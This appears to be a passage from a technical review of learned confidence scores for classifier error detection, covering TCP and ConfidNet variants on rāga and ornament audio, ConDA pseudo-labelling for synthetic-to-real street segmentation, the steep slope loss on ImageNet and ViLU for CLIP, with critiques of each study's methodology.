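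The rows for α = 1/12 and for 20 errors per batch are identical to the final test result. Singh and colleagues describe no separate validation set, so they appear to have chosen both settings by their scores on the test clips. That makes the winning score higher than it would be on new clips. With the other six penalties, TCP-alpha averages 89.4, which reduces its lead over TCP from 13 points to 6. TCP also used the batch mix that worked best for TCP-alpha. Changing the mix moved TCP-alpha's AUPR-Error by as much as 45 points, so a mix chosen for TCP might have narrowed the lead further.

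MSP and the trained networks also may not have been tested on the same clips. The false-positive rates of all five scores that need no trained network, including entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, are exact multiples of 0.25%, as they would be with 400 errors in the test set. None of the trained networks' rates in the main comparison is a multiple of 0.25%, so they may come from a different set of clips or a different way of calculating the rate. If the sets had different error rates, the AUPR-Error figures for MSP and the trained networks aren't directly comparable, though comparisons among the trained networks would still hold.

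The rejection results raise the same doubt. Singh and colleagues report that rejecting the lowest-scoring 8% of clips raises macro-F1 from 0.89 to about 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 is its average over the classes. The classifier gets one answer in nine wrong, or about 11 in every hundred clips. Even with a perfect ranking, rejecting 8 of those hundred clips would remove only 8 errors and leave an accuracy of just under 97%. Macro-F1 can be higher than accuracy when the remaining errors fall mainly in common classes, but a macro-F1 above the highest possible accuracy needs some explanation.

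### Clips from the same concert

Singh and Arora divided the songs into training and test sets before cutting them into clips, so the rāga classifier was not tested on clips from concerts it had trained on. Singh and colleagues don't say how they divided the clips for the confidence network. The ratio of eight correct answers to one error matches the classifier's accuracy on new recordings, which suggests they took the errors from recordings held out from the classifier and then divided those again.

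If the data were split by clip, the test would be much too easy. The recordings average 23 minutes, or about 46 clips each. A classifier that misjudges the rāga of a concert will probably do so in many of its clips, which share a singer, instruments and recording conditions. With four fifths of those clips in the training set, a confidence network could learn to recognise the concert and give low scores to the remaining clips. It would then appear to detect errors extremely well without having learned anything that applies to a new concert. An AUROC of 99.46 would be less surprising with this split than with a split by recording. A test on whole unseen concerts would show whether the network can detect errors in new recordings.

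### Ornaments in singing

The second task is to label vocal ornaments, such as glides, grace notes and oscillations between notes. *Recognizing Ornaments in Vocal Indian Art Music with Active Annotation* (Kumar, Singh and Arora, 2025) presents a dataset of 212 recordings by two singers, with the start and end of each ornament marked. Singh and colleagues used the second singer's recordings, just under three hours of audio. Their classifier makes a prediction for each short frame of a ten-second clip. It has a macro-F1 of 0.69 and makes about one error for every 2.2 correct predictions.

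They kept the configuration they had chosen for rāgas:

| Score | AUPR-Error | AUROC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.34 | 77.14 | 68.66 |
| Ratio | 71.21 | 89.22 | 47.88 |
| TCP | 76.62 | 92.31 | 33.46 |
| Right-or-wrong labels | 81.58 | 92.90 | 35.30 |
| TCP-alpha | 86.01 | 95.80 | 19.13 |

This is a better comparison of targets than the one on rāgas. The settings weren't chosen for this task. The batches have 44 correct answers to 20 errors, the same 2.2-to-1 ratio as the data, so their balance hardly matters, although a network trained on ordinary batches would have lacked the class weights.

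Right-or-wrong labels beat TCP by 5 points of AUPR-Error here, whereas Corbière and colleagues found that TCP did better on images and road scenes. According to the theory, right-or-wrong labels do better when errors are plentiful, and the classifier gets nearly a third of these frames wrong. TCP-alpha still scores 4.4 points higher than the labels. That lead is far smaller than the one on rāgas, but it is better evidence that keeping some detail about errors helps.

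The data split is a concern for this task too. To keep ornaments whole, Kumar and colleagues started a new clip at the beginning of any ornament that the previous clip had cut off, so neighbouring clips share some audio. In their main experiment they randomly assigned 70% of the data to training, 20% to testing and 10% to validation, but they don't say whether they divided recordings or clips. Singh and colleagues don't say how they divided the data for the confidence network. If they divided clips, some of the same frames could be in both the training and test sets.

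Many of the errors may also be easy to find and unimportant. Kumar and colleagues note that nobody can mark the exact boundary of an ornament, so they also scored their classifier with a tolerance of 200 milliseconds. Singh and colleagues don't mention a tolerance. If many of the errors fall near boundaries, a confidence network would catch them just by giving low scores to the frames there.

For ornaments, Singh and colleagues report that rejecting 20% of frames raises macro-F1 from 0.69 to about 0.95. The classifier mislabels 31 of every 100 frames, so rejecting 20 leaves at least 11 errors among the other 80, for an accuracy of at most 86%. Macro-F1 could reach 0.95 only if those errors were concentrated in one or two very common classes.

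### Moving to a second music collection

Singh and colleagues then applied the rāga classifier, without retraining it, to Saraga, a separate collection of concert recordings made under different conditions. Saraga covers 11 of the 12 rāgas. The classifier's macro-F1 fell to 0.76, and it made one error for every 3.2 correct answers.

| Score | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.39 | 80.61 |
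| Ordinary regression | 80.14 | 88.56 |
| TCP-alpha, no Saraga labels | 40.16 | 62.61 |
| TCP-alpha, 5% of Saraga training clips | 97.90 | 98.21 |
| TCP-alpha, 10% | 97.28 | 98.78 |
| TCP-alpha, 20% | 97.92 | 98.60 |
| TCP-alpha, 40% | 98.77 | 99.36 |

The confidence network's AUROC fell from 99.46 on the first collection to 62.61 on the second, far below that of MSP, which lost only 3 points. The network had learned which features go with errors in the first set of recordings, and much of what it learned didn't apply to the second. Someone who installed such a network and then began to receive recordings from another source would have been better off using MSP.

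The result for the network trained by ordinary regression is hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues don't say which collection it was trained on. If it was the first, ordinary training transferred to Saraga much better than balanced training did, which is a serious drawback to set against the gains from balanced batches. If it was Saraga, the result shows only that labels from the new collection are useful.

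Fine-tuning on 5% of the Saraga training clips raised AUPR-Error to 97.90, and eight times as many labels added less than a point. Singh and colleagues conclude that a few labels are enough to adapt the network to a new domain. However, Singh and Arora's earlier test on Saraga used only 23 recordings, and only one for some rāgas. If this test used the same recordings and drew the 5% at random from their clips, the labelled clips would probably include some from most of the concerts in the test set. The result would then show that a network can adapt to particular concerts after training on some clips from each. Adapting to a new collection is harder, and testing it would require labelled and test clips from different concerts.

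### Classifiers that output a distribution

Corbière, Lafon and colleagues (2021) also applied the recipe to evidential classifiers, in *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition*. An evidential classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities instead of a single list. The distribution is defined by one positive number per class. Outputs of (10, 10, 1) and (100, 100, 10) give the same average probabilities, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. Corbière's group uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the output is from an ideal distribution concentrated on the predicted class. As with MSP, a confident error scores well on this measure. They therefore replace the predicted class with the true one, as TCP does, and train a second network, KLoSNet, with squared error to predict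 the result. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, KLoSNet's target is the classifier's own training loss, so it is also a loss predictor.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports that KLoSNet detects errors on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 92.5, against 90.2 for ConfidNet and 87.6 for MSP, all on the same evidential VGG-16 classifier. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, KLoSNet and ConfidNet score about the same, at 86.9 and 87.1. Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 is possible without a second network, since dissonance, a formula that measures conflict between classes in the classifier's output, reaches 91.9. ConfidNet also scored 92.12 on an ordinary VGG-16 in the original 2019 experiments, so there is little reason to switch to an evidential classifier just to find errors. KLoSNet's main purpose is to detect both errors and unfamiliar images with a single score. When TinyImageNet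 images were mixed into the CIFAR-10 test, its AUROC for detecting both was 91.2, against 88.3 for ConfidNet.

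## Choosing pseudo-labels for a new domain

The confidence network for rāgas failed on a second music collection because its training data came from the first. Street scenes pose the same problem, which is hard to avoid because labelling them takes so long. A photograph from Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, takes about an hour and a half to label, and a scene in bad weather can take 3.3 hours (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing*). Video-game frames are much faster to label. *Uncertainty Reduction for Model Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) gives an average of 7 seconds per frame for GTA5, a set of 24,966 labelled images from the game Grand Theft Auto V. At these rates, the whole game set takes about 49 hours to label, while the 2,975 training images in Cityscapes take nearly 4,500 hours.

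A network trained only on the game does badly on photographs because the lighting and textures differ. Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant to improve its performance on photographs by using labelled images from the source domain (here the game) and unlabelled images from the target domain (here the photographs).

The usual score is intersection-over-union, or IoU. For one class, it is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. If a bus covers 100 pixels and the network labels 80 pixels "bus", 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60/(100 + 80 − 60), or 50%. Mean IoU is the average over all classes (19 in Cityscapes), so trains count as much as roads even though they cover far fewer pixels.

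### Training on the network's own predictions

Self-training starts from a network that some other method has already partly adapted. The network labels the target photographs, and a new network trains on these pseudo-labels together with the true labels from the game. The new network can then supply pseudo-labels for another round.

The new network may learn the old one's mistakes. Suppose the old network gives a patch of sidewalk probabilities of 0.7 for road and 0.3 for sidewalk. The pseudo-label is "road", so training on it teaches the new network to label such patches as road, perhaps with a probability above 0.7. A network tends to make the same mistake on similar pixels, so its mistakes are less likely to cancel out than random ones. Researchers call this self-reinforcement "confirmation bias".

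In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a network trained on the source domain had a mean IoU of about 34% without adaptation. An earlier self-training method that kept 70% of its pseudo-labels raised this to 48%, but the same number of true labels would have raised it to 63%. Wrong labels therefore lowered mean IoU by about 15 points, roughly as much as self-training had raised it.

Schlegel, Shubhangi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared three sets of pseudo-labels for Cityscapes. The set with 33% of its labels correct didn't improve on the mean IoU of 20.0 without adaptation. The sets with 46% and 62% correct raised it to 25.0 and 26.3. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than the quantity, but the more accurate sets were also larger, covering 6% and 10% of pixels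 compared with 4%, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of quality and quantity.

The usual protection against wrong pseudo-labels is a confidence threshold. Pixels that score above it keep their pseudo-labels, and training ignores the rest. A low threshold admits many errors, but a high one may leave little except easy pixels, such as sky and the middle of the road. A confidence score that more reliably ranks correct predictions above wrong ones allows the same coverage with fewer errors.

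Before ConDA, methods mostly ranked pixels by their maximum softmax probability (MSP). Saporta, Vu and colleagues argued in *ESL* that MSP is a poor measure of confidence and used entropy instead. But entropy, like MSP, ignores which class each probability belongs to. The same researchers then joined Corbière and Thome to try predicted TCP in ConDA.

### How ConDA works

ConDA (confidence learning in domain adaptation) starts from a segmentation network that has already had one round of adaptation. In the main experiments, that round uses AdvEnt, which trains the network to produce similar entropy maps for game images and photographs. Corbière and colleagues then freeze the segmentation network and attach a confidence network that scores every pixel.

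The game images have labels, so TCP is known at each of their pixels, and the confidence network learns to predict it with the squared-error loss described earlier, L_conf. The photographs have no labels, so they contribute nothing to this loss. If the network is trained on L_conf alone, nothing ensures that its scores for photographs are sensible.

A second loss brings the photographs in. Another network, the discriminator D, looks at a confidence map and estimates the probability that it came from a game image. With C(x) for the confidence map of image x, and s and t for source and target, the discriminator minimises

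L_D = −mean log D(C(x_s)) − mean log(1 − D(C(x_t)))

The confidence network tries to make its maps of photographs pass for maps of game images. Its full loss is

L_C = L_conf − λ · mean log D(C(x_t))

with λ = 0.001. If the discriminator gives a photograph's map a probability of only 0.1 of coming from the game, the penalty before weighting is −log 0.1 = 2.3. If the map is good enough to leave the discriminator undecided, at 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69. The two networks train in alternation. This adversarial loss applies only to photographs, while regression on TCP holds the scores for game images in place, so most of the adjustment should happen on the photographs.

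(Taken literally, the published L_conf adds up squared errors over all the pixels in an image. A GTA5 frame has about two million, so an average squared error of 0.01 would add up to 20,000, against an adversarial term of about 0.002. The discriminator would then have almost no influence, so the experiments presumably averaged over pixels.)

ConDA also replaces the 1×1 convolutions of the basic per-pixel network, because objects in a street scene vary greatly in size. It applies four atrous convolutions to the features in parallel, each with a different spacing between the positions it reads. With a spacing of six, a 3×3 filter covers an area 13 positions wide using only nine weights per channel. Each branch continues with four ordinary 3×3 convolutions. The network then adds the four results, enlarges the sum to the size of the image and applies a sigmoid. Fine-tuning a copy of the encoder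 had produced most of the gain with VGG-16, but Corbière and colleagues didn't do it for ConDA because it would have taken too much memory.

The confidence network then scores each pixel in the photographs, and pixels that score above a threshold δ keep their predicted class as a pseudo-label. A new segmentation network trains from scratch on the original adaptation loss plus cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels, weighted equally. Corbière and colleagues did this twice for GTA5 to Cityscapes and once for the other benchmarks. Collecting pseudo-labels takes about 10% longer with the confidence network than with MSP. The finished segmentation network runs at its usual speed because it doesn't need the confidence network.

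### Results on street photographs

In adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, ConDA reached a mean IoU of 49.9 on the 500 validation photographs. AdvEnt alone scored 45.5, and the best competing method, the entropy-based method of Saporta and colleagues, scored 48.6.

Replacing MSP with the score from ConDA's confidence network added only 0.9 of the 4.4 points gained over AdvEnt. Self-training AdvEnt with MSP already gave 49.0, above the best rival. Part of that gain may come from the training images, since Corbière and colleagues first used an image-translation network to make the game frames look more like photographs.

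*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* makes the same comparison on two other benchmarks. Both use SYNTHIA's 9,400 computer-generated street scenes as the source. One targets Cityscapes, with 16 classes, and the other targets Mapillary Vistas, with 18,000 unlabelled training photographs and the classes merged into seven. AdaptSegNet and DADA are alternative starting methods, and DADA also uses depth information from the synthetic scenes. All figures are mean IoU.

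| Benchmark and starting method | No self-training | Self-training with MSP | Self-training with ConDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes, AdaptSegNet | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes, AdvEnt | 45.5 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, AdvEnt | 41.2 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| SYNTHIA to Mapillary, AdvEnt | 65.2 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| SYNTHIA to Mapillary, DADA | 67.6 | 70.9 | 72.0 |

ConDA beats MSP in all five rows, by about one point on average. Each result is a single figure with no spread, so any one difference could be due to chance. If the two scores were equally good and the rows were independent, ConDA would win all five about once in 32 times, but the rows aren't entirely independent. The fourth row is the most favourable to ConDA, because self-training with MSP brought no improvement there.

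Corbière and colleagues also checked the pseudo-labels against the true labels for Cityscapes' training photographs, which adaptation methods aren't allowed to use. At every coverage from 70% to 90%, a larger share of pseudo-labels was correct with ConDA than with MSP. ConDA had the same advantage on the SYNTHIA benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ranking improved. In the retraining itself, though, ConDA kept 82.0% of pixels and MSP 80.5%, so a small part of the 0.9 points might come from having more labels.

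The gain was uneven across classes. ConDA's IoU for sidewalks was 56.9, against 43.9 for the best rival, and this one class accounts for more than half of its lead in mean IoU. ConDA was behind on eight of the 19 classes, including people, riders, traffic lights and signs, which a car maker might well care about more.

### The ablation and a mismatch in the text

To find out what each addition contributed, Corbière and colleagues removed the discriminator, the multi-scale layers or both. Their published table for GTA5 to Cityscapes gives these results:

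| Confidence network | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 47.6 |
| With multi-scale layers | 48.5 |
| With discriminator | 49.0 |
| With both (ConDA) | 49.9 |

According to the table, the discriminator adds 1.4 points with or without the multi-scale layers, and those layers add 0.9 with or without the discriminator. The accompanying text gives the same gains for each component alone, but only 0.8 for adding the discriminator to the multi-scale network and 0.3 for adding the multi-scale layers to the network with a discriminator. Those figures imply a score of 49.3 for the full method.

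The discrepancy probably arises because the table mixes two starting methods. According to a class-by-class version in the appendix, the ablation used AdaptSegNet and the full method scored 49.4. In the earlier comparison, ConDA scored 49.3 with AdaptSegNet and 49.9 with AdvEnt. If the table does mix the two, the text is right, the last row should be about 49.3 rather than 49.9, and the benefits of the two additions overlap.

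Self-training AdaptSegNet with MSP gave 48.3, so the basic confidence network, at 47.6, was worse than having no confidence network. Adding the multi-scale layers brought it just above MSP, and only the versions with a discriminator were clearly better. A basic confidence network had detected errors better than MSP on CamVid, where the training and test scenes came from the same dataset. Here the network had learned from game images which features go with errors, and apparently not enough of that carried over to photographs.

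### Can matching the maps hide errors?

One objection to the discriminator is that the adversarial loss penalises a difference that the confidence maps ought to show. A network trained on game images will usually make more mistakes on photographs, so its confidence maps for photographs ought to have more areas of low confidence.

Suppose the segmentation network labels 95% of pixels correctly in the game and 80% in photographs, and the confidence network gives a high score to every correct pixel and a low score to every error. The discriminator can then recognise a photograph by its larger area of low scores. To fool the discriminator, the confidence network has to give high scores to 95% of the photograph's pixels, although only 80% are correct. A threshold that would have kept only correct pixels now keeps at least 15 errors in every 95 pixels, so about 16% or more of the pseudo-labels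 are wrong.

If the confidence network raises the scores for photographs but keeps them in the same order, choosing the top 80% of pixels still gives the same pseudo-labels, and only selection by a fixed threshold would be worse. But the adversarial loss doesn't require the order to stay the same. The discriminator takes a whole map as input, so it could also penalise an unusual patch of low confidence, such as one over an object that never appears in the game, and that patch may be where the errors are.

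The ablation suggests that the benefits outweigh this harm. Adding the discriminator raised mean IoU by 1.4 points for the basic network and by about 0.8 for the multi-scale one. If its main effect had been to let more errors through, the retrained networks should have got worse. The discriminator may help by making the confidence network stop relying on features that behave differently in the two domains. Corbière and colleagues also found that it made training more stable. The adversarial loss has a small weight, and AdvEnt or AdaptSegNet has already reduced the difference between domains, so the maps may never match closely enough to hide many errors.

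The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from the segmentation network's performance after retraining and not from the confidence scores themselves. ConDA kept slightly more pixels than MSP did, which suggests that its scores might be too high. An exact estimate of average TCP can't exceed MSP, so with the same threshold it should never keep more pixels. ConDA therefore either used a lower threshold or overestimated TCP. Measuring AUROC on labelled photographs with and without the discriminator would be a more direct test, and Cityscapes has the labels for it. Until someone does this, using ConDA's scores with a fixed safety threshold in a new domain would be unwise.

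### No trains

ConDA's IoU for trains was 0.0, but it started from AdvEnt, whose IoU was only 1.7. A confidence network can keep or discard a predicted class, but can't replace it. If the starting network labels nearly every train a bus, even perfect confidence scores would only remove the wrong labels, and the new network would have almost no correctly labelled trains to train on.

Other self-training methods did better on this class. CBST, which balances the classes among its pseudo-labels so that common ones don't dominate, reached 16.0. MRKLD, a method from *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* (2019) that discourages overconfidence in the pseudo-labels, reached 26.9. Their mean IoUs, 45.9 and 47.1, were lower than ConDA's. But if ConDA had matched MRKLD on trains alone, its mean would have risen by 1.4 points to 51.3, more than it gained by replacing MSP.

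### The benchmark since then

Scores on GTA5 to Cityscapes have risen substantially. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report 77.4, with 83.4 for trains. *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) reports 77.5 for an addition to MIC, a strong earlier method. Scores may rise further, since *ICM* (2026) describes MIC as significantly stronger when it uses DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. However, *ICM* tested on a different benchmark, adapting from Cityscapes to bad weather.

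Part of the increase comes from better segmentation networks. With DeepLabV2, the older network that ConDA used, the method of Cheon and colleagues scores 65.4, which is 15.5 points above ConDA. A newer transformer-based network adds the other 12 points. ConDA's gain of about one point over MSP looks small by comparison.

None of the recent methods whose selection rules are described here uses predicted TCP. Cheon and colleagues write that most existing work still keeps pseudo-labels whose softmax confidence exceeds a threshold, and they themselves use an MSP threshold of 0.968. Fan and colleagues use entropy to filter out noisy pixels. A practical obstacle may be that ConDA needs a frozen network whose errors it can learn, whereas many current methods keep updating the network that supplies the pseudo-labels throughout training. One could in principle update a confidence network at the same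 time, but its targets would keep changing.

Newer methods also try to label some doubtful pixels rather than discard them all. Cheon and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects without classifying them. If all the confident pixels inside an outline have the same class, they assign that class to the whole object, including pixels that a threshold would have rejected.

Schlegel and colleagues take the labels from a vision-language model, which matches image regions to written class names. They argue that a segmentation network's own confidence is least reliable under a strong distribution shift, when self-training most depends on it. ConDA avoids this problem only in part, because it learns from real errors but its labelled examples of them come only from the game. An outside model can also suggest a class that the segmentation network missed. The results so far are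 modest. Their best pseudo-labels alone gave a mean IoU of 26.3 on Cityscapes, while recomputing the network's normalisation statistics on unlabelled photographs gave 33.0. Adding pseudo-labels raised that to 36.0.

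## Tests on ImageNet and on vision-language models

ImageNet has a thousand classes, compared with a hundred in the hardest set of photographs from the original experiments. It has 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained confidence networks on ImageNet, and TCP did badly.

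Luo and colleagues scored the answers of two classifiers. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts a picture into patches and compares every patch with every other. It got 83.9% of the validation photographs right. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, got 68.7%. Each design also served as the encoder of a confidence network, which made four pairings of classifier and confidence network. The encoder started from its pretrained weights, and a last layer turned its features into a single number. The researchers fine-tuned each confidence network on ImageNet's training set, using the same learning rate and other settings for every loss.

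The table gives AUROC on the validation photographs, averaged over three runs with a spread of about one point or less. Cross-entropy and the focal loss use right-or-wrong labels.

| Confidence network | Classifier | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | TCP | Steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT | 51.62 | 52.38 | 60.14 | 73.68 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 51.24 | 51.26 | 66.23 | 74.31 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT | 53.43 | 52.37 | 55.55 | 64.34 |
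| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 52.36 | 51.43 | 62.73 | 67.92 |

With cross-entropy, the ranking is barely better than chance. TCP beats it in every row, as it did in the original experiments, and the steep slope loss beats TCP by 5 to 14 points. The second and fourth rows also show that a ViT ranks ResNet-50's answers better than a second ResNet-50 does. This fits the idea that features from outside a classifier can hold information the classifier lacks.

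### Why errors are hard to learn here

Luo and colleagues blame the imbalance between correct answers and errors. Most training examples are correct answers, so a network can get a low loss by rating every answer as trustworthy. But as with the rāga classifier, imbalance alone shouldn't, in theory, change the ranking.

Memorisation is a more likely cause. The classifiers had already trained on these photographs, so they made fewer errors on them than on new photographs, and those errors were probably less typical. A network the size of ViT can memorise which photographs were misclassified without learning anything that applies to others. TCP training can also learn from MSP on correct answers, but MSP is probably close to 1 for nearly all memorised photographs, which leaves little variation to learn from. Training on held-out photographs would test this explanation, but Luo and colleagues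 trained only on the training set.

Their loss keeps the right-or-wrong labels and changes the cost of each mistake. The confidence network's output z is the distance of a picture's features from a dividing plane, positive on the side where the network trusts the answer. Write s for z squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. The loss is then

exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺) for a correct answer

exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻) for an error

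Each loss curve is zero at full trust for correct answers, or at full distrust for errors, and gets steeper towards the opposite end. For the ViT encoder, α⁺ is 1 and α⁻ is 3, so the loss is 20.0 for fully trusting an error but only 2.4 for fully distrusting a correct answer.

Suppose the network can't tell a group of pictures apart, and the classifier is wrong on a share r of them. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

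s = ¼ ln((1 − r) / (3r))

This falls as r rises and passes through zero at r = 1/4, so the network predicts an error once a quarter of such answers are wrong, compared with half under cross-entropy. Groups of answers are ranked in the same order as with ordinary right-or-wrong labels, except where s reaches its limits, in groups with almost no errors or almost only errors. With unlimited data the steep slope loss would therefore have no advantage in ranking, so its gain on ImageNet must come from how the network learns from a limited set of errors.

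Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their loss, which has a fixed maximum. This lets them bound the difference between its average on the training data and its average on new data. TCP's loss has a maximum too, although they write that it doesn't. The target and the sigmoid output both lie between 0 and 1, so their squared difference can't exceed 1. With a ViT encoder, the same bound is therefore twenty times tighter for TCP than for the steep slope loss. For either loss, the bound doesn't limit the number of badly ranked answers.

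The two losses perform almost equally on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 92.22 for the steep slope loss and 92.12 for TCP. On MNIST, it was 98.83 for the steep slope loss and 98.82 for TCP, though TCP had a higher AUPR-Error (45.89 against 40.86).

### The missing baseline

Luo and colleagues report MSP results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but omit MSP from their main ImageNet comparison. Other studies have measured its AUROC for similar classifiers. Shin and Kim report 87.8 for one ViT-B/16 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 86.5 for another. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* reports 88.5 for a larger ViT, the best of its 523 classifiers.

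The steep slope loss reached 73.68, which means it put about 26% of pairs in the wrong order, roughly twice as many as MSP did for the two ViT-B/16 classifiers. Those classifiers had different weights from the one Luo and colleagues used, but a 13-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. With this ViT, using its MSP would almost certainly have worked better than training a confidence network.

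TCP's score of 60.14 looks like the result of a fault in the training rather than a limit on what a network can learn from TCP. A network that merely reproduced MSP should have scored in the eighties, and this one started from an encoder whose features are enough to compute MSP. Still, the study shows that ConfidNet's recipe doesn't work on ImageNet without care.

*Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (2022) narrowed the gap by applying meta-learning to the steep slope network. Each training step makes a trial update on one batch, tests the updated network on a second batch, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on both. The second batch alternates between having a different share of errors, anywhere from none to all, and having pictures in a different visual style. This raised AUROC on ImageNet from 73.68 to 78.60, again without an MSP result for comparison. The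 new score is still about eight points below the one MSP achieved on Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16 classifiers.

The same work tested two simpler remedies for the shortage of errors, using TCP as the target. Showing errors more often lowered AUPR-Error on MNIST from 45.89 to 33.57, and giving them more weight lowered it to 31.67. Neither made much difference on CIFAR-10. Balanced batches had more than tripled TCP's AUPR-Error on rāgas, so their benefit evidently depends on the data or details of the method.

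### A threshold of one in a thousand

Luo and colleagues also report the share of errors each network detects at a fixed threshold. With ViT in both roles, the steep slope loss detected 38.3% of errors. TCP detected none in any of the four pairings.

The threshold explains this, because TCP counts an error as caught only if its score is below 1/K, which is 0.001 for a thousand classes. An oracle TCP below 1/K guarantees that the answer is wrong, but a confidence network learns an average TCP, which is at least the chance that the answer is right multiplied by MSP. If MSP is 0.9, the score can fall below 0.001 only when the answer has less than a 0.11% chance of being right. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would score at least 0.18, even though it is probably wrong.

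The results on CIFAR-10 confirm that a method's failure to catch any errors has little to do with how well it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. TCP caught none of the errors there either, although its AUROC was 92.12. Even the steep slope loss caught none on MNIST, with an AUROC of 98.83.

Another odd result suggests that TCP was evaluated with two thresholds. With ViT scoring ResNet-50, TCP kept 94% of the correct answers and caught no errors. A single threshold would then have rejected 6% of the correct answers and none of the errors, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 66. The figures would make sense if a correct answer counted as kept only if it scored above 1/2, and an error counted as caught only if it scored below 1/K.

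A fairer comparison sets each network's threshold so that it keeps 95% of correct answers. TCP then detects 55% of errors on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with two ViTs, it detects 12%, compared with 20% for the steep slope loss and 7% for cross-entropy.

### AUPR-Error in the wrong direction

On ImageNet, the methods rank in the opposite order by AUPR-Error to their order by AUROC. With ViT in both roles, AUPR-Error is 15.80 for cross-entropy, 12.96 for TCP and 10.26 for the steep slope loss. The classifier gets 16.1% of the photographs wrong, so random scores would give an AUPR-Error of about 16.1, and the worst possible ranking would give about 8.5. According to these figures, the network with the best AUROC ranks errors almost as badly as possible.

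AUPR-Error depends only on the order of the scores, not on how many exceed a threshold. Labeling nearly every answer trustworthy therefore can't be why a network has a high AUPR-Error, though Luo and colleagues give that as the reason.

A reversed sign in the calculation would explain the figures much better. If the scores of correct answers and errors follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 73.68 corresponds to an AUPR-Error of about 37. With the sign reversed, so that the most trusted answers are ranked as the likeliest errors, the AUPR-Error would be about 10.2, almost exactly the published figure. For TCP, the same reversal gives about 12.7, against a published 12.96. The meta-learning study has the same problem, with an AUPR-Error of 10.33 and an AUROC of 78.60. AUROC is therefore the more reliable measure for ImageNet.

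### Altered photographs

Luo and colleagues also tested the ViT networks, without retraining, on three altered versions of the validation photographs. One version had a changed style, another had small perturbations designed to fool the classifier, and the third had the strongest level of defocus blur from a standard test of image corruption. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Photographs | Classifier's accuracy | Cross-entropy | TCP | Steep slope loss |
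|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 51.62 | 60.14 | 73.68 |
| Stylised | 15.9% | 49.07 | 57.29 | 67.68 |
| Adversarial | 6.1% | 51.28 | 55.81 | 65.36 |
| Blurred | 31.8% | 50.13 | 54.27 | 64.34 |

The steep slope loss still leads TCP by about ten points on each altered set, but its own score falls by six to nine points. Rejection helps much more on some sets than on others. At its fixed threshold, the predictor trained with this loss accepts 23% of the stylised photographs, and the classifier is right on 31% of those, compared with 16% of all the stylised photographs. On the adversarial photographs, rejection raises accuracy only from 6% to 7%.

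### Classifying by description

A confidence network for an ordinary classifier usually has to learn from photographs the classifier has already fitted, a difficulty that vision-language models avoid. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on captioned pictures from the web taught the encoders to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and CLIP picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

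The similarities become probabilities through a softmax:

p_k = exp(v·t_k / τ) / (exp(v·t_1 / τ) + … + exp(v·t_K / τ))

Here v is the embedding of the photograph, t_k is the embedding of the k-th description, and the temperature τ is a constant that CLIP learned during training. The largest p_k serves as a confidence score, just as MSP does for an ordinary classifier. (Papers on vision-language models call it maximum concept matching, or MCM.)

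*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a confidence network for vision-language models. Nicolas Thome, one of the researchers behind ConfidNet, is a co-author. The paper starts from the observation that how hard a photograph is to classify depends on the candidate descriptions. A white American Eskimo dog is easy to identify when the other options are cats but hard when one is a Siberian husky, which CLIP can choose with high confidence. ConfidNet takes only the image features as input, so it cannot directly take the list of descriptions into account.

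ViLU combines three embeddings. It takes the photograph's embedding, that of the description CLIP chose, and a weighted average of all the descriptions on the list. An attention layer learns to set the weights separately for each photograph. Four further layers turn these inputs into an estimated probability that CLIP is wrong. The training target is a right-or-wrong label, with cross-entropy as the loss. Errors get a weight of

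w = ln(1 + correct / wrong) = −ln(error rate)

in each batch. At an error rate of 10% an error counts 2.3 times as much as a correct answer. At 37% the weight is almost exactly 1.

If the list of classes is fixed, the photograph's embedding already determines which description CLIP chooses, so the two text inputs add no information. They can still help, because the network doesn't have to learn a thousand descriptions from examples. They are essential if the list changes, because the photograph's embedding alone then no longer determines CLIP's choice.

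### ViLU, ConfidNet and MSP

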